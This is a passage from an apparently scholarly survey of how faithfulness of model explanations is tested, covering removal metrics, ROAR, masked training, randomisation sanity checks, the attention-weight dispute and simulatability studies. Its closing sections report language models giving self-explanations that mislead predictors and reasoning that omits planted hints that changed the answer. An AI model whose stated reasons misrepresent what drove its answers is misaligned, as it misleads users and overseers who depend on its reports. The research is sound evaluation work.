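The single-removal effects pass the first test perfectly, by definition. They fail the second because their sum includes the 4 points from *H* and *U* twice. The Shapley values predict the total exactly but understate the effect of removing *H* or *U* alone.

Yeh and colleagues prove that the attributions with the lowest infidelity depend on how the input is changed. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the plain gradient has the lowest infidelity. If the only change is replacing the input with the reference input, any attributions that add up to the score difference have zero infidelity, including those from integrated gradients. If the changes remove random groups of features with the weights that Kernel SHAP uses, the Shapley values have the lowest infidelity. Yeh and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage, since one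 can choose the changes that matter and derive a new method from them. It also means that readers learn little from a claim of low infidelity unless the changes are described.

Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, the most that an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. People tend to distrust an explanation that varies for no apparent reason, so lower sensitivity is better. But an explanation that is identical for every input has zero sensitivity, the best possible score, so Yeh and colleagues use this measure only together with infidelity.

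### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four yes/no features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They use these single removals to calculate infidelity.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
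|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features score only 1 when kept alone, because the first feature contributes little without the third and fourth. The model is not especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. This example proves that the tests are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show how often they conflict on real models.

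Shanklin and colleagues divide a test into three parts to locate such conflicts. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. The assessment is a rule for what counts as a favourable result on each input, and the aggregation combines the results into a single number. They describe eight published tests this way. For example, comprehensiveness and one kind of deletion curve both use the fall in the score as their assessment and differ only in their comparisons. Another test replaces infidelity's average squared error with the correlation between predicted and actual changes. Halving every attribution does not change that correlation but can greatly increase the infidelity.

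Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why tests might disagree. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share an idea that is too incomplete to determine how to test it. Or they may have several imperfect ways of measuring one agreed quantity. Shanklin and colleagues favor the second reason. All eight tests check a claim against the model's scores, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation claims. On this view, researchers need to justify a test for a particular use rather than look for a single true measure.

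The credit model supports Shanklin and colleagues against the third reason, because its measurements are already exact and more precision can't bring the three lists together. Their case against the first reason is weaker. The framework admits only tests that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so the eight tests were bound to share that standard. A researcher who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal steps would reject that standard. Shanklin and colleagues do limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of features.

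Other researchers think that some of the tests are bad. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a component that detects whether words have been removed from a text, and uses this to improve the results of ERASER's two tests. On the reports of medical trials, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's performance on the task stayed the same. The score for random rankings rose from 0.05 to 0.65, far above the 0.16 that LIME achieved without the added component.

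A reader of the explanation wants to know how the model handled the complete text. The trick reveals nothing about that, even if the test correctly describes how the altered model loses confidence when the listed words are removed. Choosing a clearer claim would not fix this problem. The two diagnoses are compatible, because a test can be right for a purpose and still give misleading results.

### Unnatural inputs

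The trick works because a text with missing words looks different from the texts the model was trained on. Ordinary models can also react to this difference. If a photograph gets a much lower score once it has a grey hole in it, the hole may have removed important evidence, or the score may have dropped only because the network wasn't trained on photographs with grey holes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of the intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed, so the first network's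 accuracy fell mostly because the damage was unfamiliar.

Hase and colleagues argue that, for a particular trained model, the tester's change to the features is clearly what lowered the score, so they object to the common description of the cause as uncertain. Their concern is that the model's response to the change may depend on things a reader would never expect an explanation to reflect. In their example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester removes the word by replacing it with the mask, a special symbol for a missing word. The model saw no masks while learning this task, so its output for a lone mask depends largely on its design and the random numbers from which training began. Every explanation of this model then depends on that arbitrary output.

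In the loan example, each mark has only two ordinary values, so removing a mark doesn't require a special symbol. Removing it can still produce a combination of marks that no real applicant has.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester uses the method being tested to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30% or more with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network does badly, the method must have found pixels that contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition to average out chance differences.

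The first test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed. On three collections of photographs, rankings by plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of such rankings, did much better.

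But ROAR tests a retrained model, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge is not the one they set out to explain. In the earlier example, the model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, although the two are always equal. Removing *x*₁ takes away everything this model uses, but a retrained model can learn to use *x*₂ instead and do just as well, so ROAR gives *x*₁ no credit. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that duplicate features can hide an effect, and they recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once every copy has gone. This helps with duplicates, but ROAR still measures what information the data contain. It also needs explanations for a whole dataset, so it cannot check the explanation of a single refusal.

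Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct a case in which an explanation scores better on ROAR by ignoring the model entirely. The data have two independent yes/no features, and the correct label always equals the first. If a badly trained model relies on the second, an accurate explanation ranks that feature first. ROAR then removes it, and a new model trained on what remains predicts the label perfectly. The accurate explanation therefore gets the worst possible result, while a rule that always ranks the first feature highest, without looking at the model, gets the best.

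Their experiments suggest that this affects real benchmarks. They blurred the maps of important pixels and ran ROAR again. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such problems. Some of the improvements were small. Blurring probably helps because blurry maps remove solid patches, which are harder for a network to reconstruct than scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice depends on the network, so a method can beat scattered random pixels partly because of the shape of its maps.

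### Realistic replacements

Another remedy is to replace the removed features with plausible values. For text, a separate language model can generate words that fit the gap, and the tester averages the tested model's predictions over them.

Hase and colleagues compared realistic replacement with four simpler ways of removing a word: replacing it with the mask token, blocking attention to it, deleting it, and setting its internal representation to zeros. They removed random words and measured how much accuracy each model lost, assuming it would lose less on more familiar inputs. Using the mask token and blocking attention worked best. Realistic replacement regularly lost more than 10 percentage points more accuracy than the best method.

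This result probably makes realistic replacement look worse than it is, because a plausible word can change the meaning of a sentence. If the gap is in "a ___ film", the second model may propose "dull" where the reviewer wrote "brilliant", and a good classifier should then change its prediction. A loss of accuracy therefore does not show that the input was strange. But such a replacement is also a problem for the method, because the tester wanted to remove evidence and may have added evidence for the opposite label.

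Averaging over many plausible replacements reduces this effect, but it amounts to conditioning on the remaining features, so it has the same problem with correlated features. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, the only plausible replacement for *x*₁ is its original value, so removing *x*₁ has no effect in the test, even if the model uses only *x*₁.

### Training the model on masked inputs

The third remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words before testing an explanation. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

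Training the model on texts with words removed also changed the test results. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 percentage points. Lower comprehensiveness normally counts against an explanation, but Hase and colleagues argue that the ordinary model's higher figure was misleading. A model that has never seen such texts tends to give extreme outputs for some of them, which makes it easy to find words whose removal causes a large drop in its confidence. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the ordinary model is easier to explain.

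Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this into a three-step procedure:

1. Leave half of each training batch intact and mask anywhere from none to all of the words in the other half.
2. Compare the network's activations on the masked test inputs with those on similarly masked validation texts, to detect inputs that are still unusual.
3. Mask the most important words in stages and check whether performance falls faster than with random masking.

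The second step can detect an unfamiliar input but can't prove that an input is familiar. On 16 datasets, methods that mask words were generally more faithful than methods based on gradients. This is partly, again, because the test resembles the methods that did well on it, although Madsen and colleagues also attribute the improvement to the training, which makes the masked inputs used by those methods familiar to the model.

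Their third step recalculates the importance of the remaining words after each round of masking, to deal with duplicates. This makes a large difference in the credit model, where *H* and *U* tie for the largest effect when removed singly. Once *H* is gone, removing *U* has no further effect, so the recalculated order becomes *H*, *D*, *I*, *U*, which is the best possible order for deletion. But if the lender sends an applicant one list of single effects, *H* and *U* are still at the top, and a good result for the recalculated ranking does not apply to that list.

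Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend masking from the final stage of training to all of it. Their 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked words. They consider an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and training has prepared the model for those interventions. The tests in the opening table check only the first condition. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, so preparing a model for masking need not greatly reduce its performance.

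Steerling-8B attributes an output to words in the prompt using integrated gradients, with the mask as the reference input. The mask is a better reference than a row of zeros because the model has learned to treat it as missing information. But integrated gradients also evaluates points between the mask and each word. The paper describes these points as states the model was trained on, but its training method provides only masks and whole words. The attributions can still depend on inputs the model was not trained on.

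Training on masked inputs can also change what a model depends on. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal and training sometimes hides *x*₁, the model learns to use *x*₂ when *x*₁ is missing. Removing *x*₁ then has little effect. This is a true finding about the new model, unlike ROAR's result, which describes a network nobody uses. But a lender that retrains its credit model this way can test explanations only of the new model's decisions. Applicants refused under the old model would still need an explanation of that model.

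## Checking the method on random and purpose-built models

Removal tests compare an explanation with the outputs of one model. Another kind of test asks whether the explanation would have been different if the model had been. Suppose a consultant explains every refusal by the delinquency (*D*) and the recent inquiries (*I*), because those are the marks that loan officers worry about most. For the first lender, this happens to match the top two Shapley values. Now suppose someone shuffles the lender's numbers, so that the short credit history (*H*) and high card use (*U*) count separately and the other two marks count only together:

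*s* = −6 + 4*DI* + 3*H* + 2.5*U*

The applicant with all four marks still scores 3.5, but *H* and *U* now have the largest Shapley values, 3 and 2.5. The consultant's list stays the same, so even when it was right, it never explained the model.

### Randomising what the model has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to heatmaps of images. Their first test has four steps:

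1. Make a heatmap for a trained network's prediction.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the heatmap again.
3. Continue down through the network until nothing it learned remains. For Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, this took 17 stages.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

The second test trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

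The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which locates important regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It gives sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it computes the gradient back through the network, but its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's heatmap by Guided Backpropagation's, also failed.

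Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions became random almost at once. With a black reference, the method multiplies each pixel's brightness by an average slope, so even random slopes produce a noisy copy of the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sudden changes in brightness without using a model, and its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps. Someone who judges heatmaps by eye could therefore mistake the bird's outline for evidence of why the network recognised it.

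Methods that remove features and rerun the model do better. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that they reliably pass the first test, which makes sense because they are calculated directly from the model's outputs.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Sarpong and Commey call these tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that returned random noise would get close to the best possible score, because two unrelated noise maps are about as dissimilar as the usual measure allows. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as the plain gradient. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches instead, Guided Backpropagation did much better than the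 gradient or integrated gradients.

They also point out that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change, but it is a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely changed even after complete randomisation.

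Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer a better defence. Most of the test images contain one centred object, so a random network may respond to the same object as a trained one because there is little else in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the networks being compared should respond to different things. In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of handwritten digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The random network's heatmap covered both photographs, while the trained network's covered only the espresso.

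Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model. But the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed the test on their tasks, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A heatmap that changes when the model changes is only weak evidence for a method, though one that stays the same is a reason to doubt the method on that task.

### The dispute over attention weights

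Some language networks base each prediction on a weighted average of the numbers that represent the words. These attention weights seem to provide a built-in explanation, and researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and moving them to different words should change the prediction. Neither was consistently true in networks that read the text in both directions. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients in these networks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler model that processed each word separately.

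In one negative film review, the attention weights were highest on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found different weights that were highest on "was" and gave the same score of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace suspect that the weights have so little effect because the network processes the whole text before applying them, so the numbers for "was" can contain information about "waste". In some other cases, such as medical records of patients with diabetes, a few words determined the prediction, and moving the weights did change it.

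Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without changing the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be correct without being the only one.

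They proposed four tests. First, they made all the attention weights equal. On two news datasets, performance barely fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so the model hardly needed attention there and changing the weights could show little. Second, they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that alone. It varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights less surprising. Third, they trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while using attention as differently as possible. The model managed this, but its weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had chosen for individual texts.

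Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. The table shows that model's F1 score, an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
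| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights contain useful information about which words matter, and the alternative weights contain much less, except on the anaemia records. A second model can use the original weights, but that does not show that the first model's prediction depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and that their results should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

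The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* still described the dispute as unlikely to end soon. Much of the later research intervenes on a network's internal parts, for example by activation patching, instead of inferring importance from its weights. This is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the difficulty Jain and Wallace ran into. If several parts can each produce the output, changing one may have no effect even though it was contributing.

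### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many areas without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. It lists heatmaps, probes, causal methods and sparse autoencoders that gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Sparse autoencoders rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. The title of another paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), summarises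 the finding for these autoencoders.

The salmon paper's own experiments use probes. In one, a probe was trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. It did far better than guessing at every layer, but none of the results were statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A probe can do well on a random network because the words already carry much of the information and random layers pass some of it on. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers gave better results than the random copies.

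A third experiment had a more positive result. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's initial representations of the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% by the end of the random layers, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better. Training therefore added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

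To test such a result, one applies the same method to *B* random networks and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random networks does as well as the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. One can also randomise only some layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network, depending on the alternative to be ruled out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, since it shows only that training made a difference, not that the proposed explanation is right.

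The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the model the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The best explanation *e* is the one with the lowest average error over those questions:

*L*(*e*) = E[ error between the model's answer and the answer *e* predicts ]

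Interchange intervention accuracy equals 1 − *L* when the questions are swaps of internal values. Researchers should also report how uncertain the estimate is and whether other explanations do equally well.

Sometimes testing a network on more ordinary inputs cannot show which explanation of it is right, and we have to change its internal values instead. Suppose a network copies a yes/no input into two parts, *A* and *B*, and outputs "yes" if either part contains "yes". An explanation that includes only *A* predicts every ordinary output correctly, and so does one that includes only *B*. The two are equally simple, so choosing the simpler one doesn't help. But if the input is "no" and we set *A* to "yes", the network outputs "yes", while the explanation with only *B* predicts "no". Setting only *B* to "yes" rules out the explanation with only *A* in the same way, which leaves the explanation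 that includes both parts.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell the candidates apart. The proposal also doesn't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation. It only requires them to report the choice so readers can take it into account.

### Planting the right answer

Testing an explanation method on random networks can reveal that it finds things that aren't there. To check whether a method finds what it should, researchers build data or models for which they already know the correct explanation.

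In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether four kinds of sparse autoencoder could recover known directions from artificial activations. They made each activation by adding together, on average, 20 of 3,200 directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, and the best found 43%. When all directions were equally common, the best one found 99.9%, while another found only 3 of the 3,200.

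They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The parts kept near their starting values could still learn a little, so this isn't a comparison with pure chance. But it does show that the usual scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

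Clark and colleagues also planted a clue, a watermark added to photographs of cats and dogs. In their 9,600 photographs, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. This held whether or not the watermark had been a useful clue in training. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, so novelty may also play a part.

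Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with high numbers representing dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate, but two of the five methods now gave the watermark less importance than the rest of the image, and integrated gradients mostly did too. The likely reason is again that these methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value.

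A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In one version of the training data, half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were brighter. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on brightness. When it was no longer a clue, their chance of ranking a random animal and a random vehicle correctly fell from 97% to 64%. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images however the network had been trained. Only Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation, responded to changes in lightness mainly when the network had learned to use them.

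Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mostly on salience, meaning how much something stands out in the image, rather than on its usefulness for the task. The evidence is strong for the heatmaps they tested, but they used only one type of network and the methods' default settings. They also ignored the signs of the attributions, which were what changed most for integrated gradients in the randomisation tests. Yona and Greenfeld's more encouraging results rest largely on example heatmaps, so they are weaker evidence than these measurements.

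### When the model finds another solution

Planting a clue in the data does not guarantee that the model will use it. Suppose a designer creates training data in which the lender refuses only the applicants with a delinquency, and exactly the same applicants have recent inquiries. A model trained on these data could learn to use only the inquiries. An explanation that named the inquiries would then be faithful, but the designer would mark it wrong.

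Yona and Greenfeld trust their answers only because they designed tasks on which a network cannot do well unless it uses one object and ignores the other. Clark and colleagues checked what their networks had learned by making the clue uninformative and measuring the loss of accuracy. Showing that a network ignores something is harder. Even a watermark that is equally common on cats and dogs may be useful as a suppressor, because a network can subtract it to recover the fur underneath. Some of the importance that an explanation assigns to the watermark may therefore be correct.

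The planted feature should also not stand out too much. If researchers add artificial lesions to medical scans and the lesions are brighter than the surrounding tissue, a method that only highlights bright areas will seem to work. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that blend into the image.

A tester who writes the model by hand, as with the credit model, knows exactly what it computes, but still has to decide whether the explanation should report the marks with the largest Shapley values or the marks that can each reverse the decision alone. A test that accepted only one of these lists would fail a method that correctly produced the other.

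## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

A tester can give an explanation to a person or a program, ask them to predict the model's outputs on related inputs, and count the correct predictions. This measures simulatability without requiring an approved answer to compare the explanation with, and it works the same way for a heatmap, a minimal change set or a paragraph of English. A bad model can still have a good explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, but a developer who knows it can predict exactly when the model will refuse too much or too little.

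The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show the predictor an input and the model's output.
2. Show a related input and ask what the model's output will be.
3. Add the explanation of the first output and ask again.
4. Run the model on the related input and mark both predictions.

The second step provides a baseline, which is necessary because many outputs are easy to guess. If a model treats nine out of ten related inputs in the same way as the original, someone who always predicts "no change" will be right 90% of the time, even with a worthless explanation in front of them. A high baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

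normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative number means the explanation made the predictions worse.

The result depends on which related inputs the tester chooses. Suppose a predictor knows that the refused applicant in the credit model scored 3.5 and that the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0. The related inputs are the same application with one or two of its four marks removed. Removing any two marks brings approval. Removing only the short history (*H*) or the high card use (*U*) also brings approval, but removing only the delinquency (*D*) or the recent inquiries (*I*) does not.

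| What the predictor uses | Correct, one mark removed (of 4) | Correct, two marks removed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, assumes no change | 2 | 0 |
| Top-two list *D*, *I*, assumes that the refusal depended on each | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley values, subtracted from the score | 2 | 6 |
| Minimal change sets | 4 | 6 |

With one mark removed, the normalised gain is −1 for the top-two list, 0 for the Shapley values and 1 for the minimal change sets. With two marks removed, the gain for the Shapley values is also 1.

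### Tests with people

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output on an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict how the output will change when the input changes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments designed to isolate the effect of the explanations. Participants could use an explanation however they liked, whereas removal metrics assume in advance how the score should change when certain features are removed.

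The forward test kept the explained examples separate from the test examples, because an explanation such as LIME's includes a predicted probability that reveals the model's output. Participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs on new ones, studied the same 16 again with explanations, and predicted again. The model got half the test cases wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer. They also had to answer every question, since otherwise an explanation that applied to very few inputs might have looked better than it was.

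Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 responses about models of film reviews and personal incomes from 32 undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, from an average baseline of about 71%. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. No other improvement was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so one of the two significant results could be due to chance. The margins of error were also wide, so real benefits could have gone undetected.

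In one case, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as a condition that made this rating likely. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words made the rating negative. The explanation didn't help predict this change because it described only what happens when "bittersweet" is present.

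Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but found no evidence that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. With GPT-4's own explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had altered the questions.

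Most later studies replace people with language models, which are cheaper. In Hong and Roth's tests, the same kinds of explanation raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so large gains for a language model are weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

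### Language models' explanations of themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested the self-explanations of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases were real records that differed in at most two features. Each model answered one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

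Every model's self-explanations helped on average. They raised prediction accuracy by 4 to 11 points from baselines of 64% to 75%, for normalised gains of 11% to 37%. For Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a normalised gain of 28%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. But a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalised gain of 78%, while the model's explanations achieved only 36%.

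The explanations helped partly by reducing the predictors' tendency to overpredict changes in the answer. Without an explanation, the predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% with one. Almost any sensible explanation might have had some of this effect. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gains were 28% to 33% with the substitutes and 30% to 36% with the self-explanations.

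Self-explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points over explanations from other models, and the advantage held even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. This seems reasonable, but explanations from other models provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

The paper calls roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, anyone who believed this explanation would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue again, but it chose to swerve into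 the men. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

The percentage of highly misleading explanations probably overstates how often explanations misled the predictors, since it includes cases the predictors would have got wrong without them. But the averages hide some poor results. The normalised gain was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of −30%.

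### Ranked features and self-explanations on the same test

This test works for any explanation, so it allows a direct comparison between top-ranked features and self-explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) makes this comparison for three language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Hong and Roth turned attributions into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-ranked parts of the passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

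| Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked word or word fragment | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Highest-ranked sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The top-ranked sentence helped more than an explanation written after the answer, but the top-ranked word did not help. Whether the features were words or sentences therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between attribution and self-explanation. Listing three sentences instead of one raised the average improvement from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

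The success of step-by-step reasoning calls for some caution. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama's own answers, but it also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models' answers. Most of its value must therefore have come from information about the passage. In one example, the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage does not mention the subject of the second question, which nearly gives away the answer. Mayne and colleagues, who used separate records as related cases, found instead that the Qwen models' explanations to users were more helpful than their reasoning, which was over five times as long.

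### Planted hints

There are several other ways to measure whether a written explanation is faithful, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found that they can disagree substantially. A common one is to plant a hint in the question, as Miles Turpin and colleagues did in 2023 and researchers at Anthropic did with reasoning models in 2025. *Thought Branches* (2025) summarises both studies as finding that a hint can change a model's answers even when its written reasoning never mentions the hint.

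In a typical version, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the tester first records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and one of the other options. If the model switches to that option, a second language model checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

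*CRoS* (2026) adds three precautions. The hints are always wrong, the model must answer the question correctly without them, and the questions are open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. The explanation must also acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

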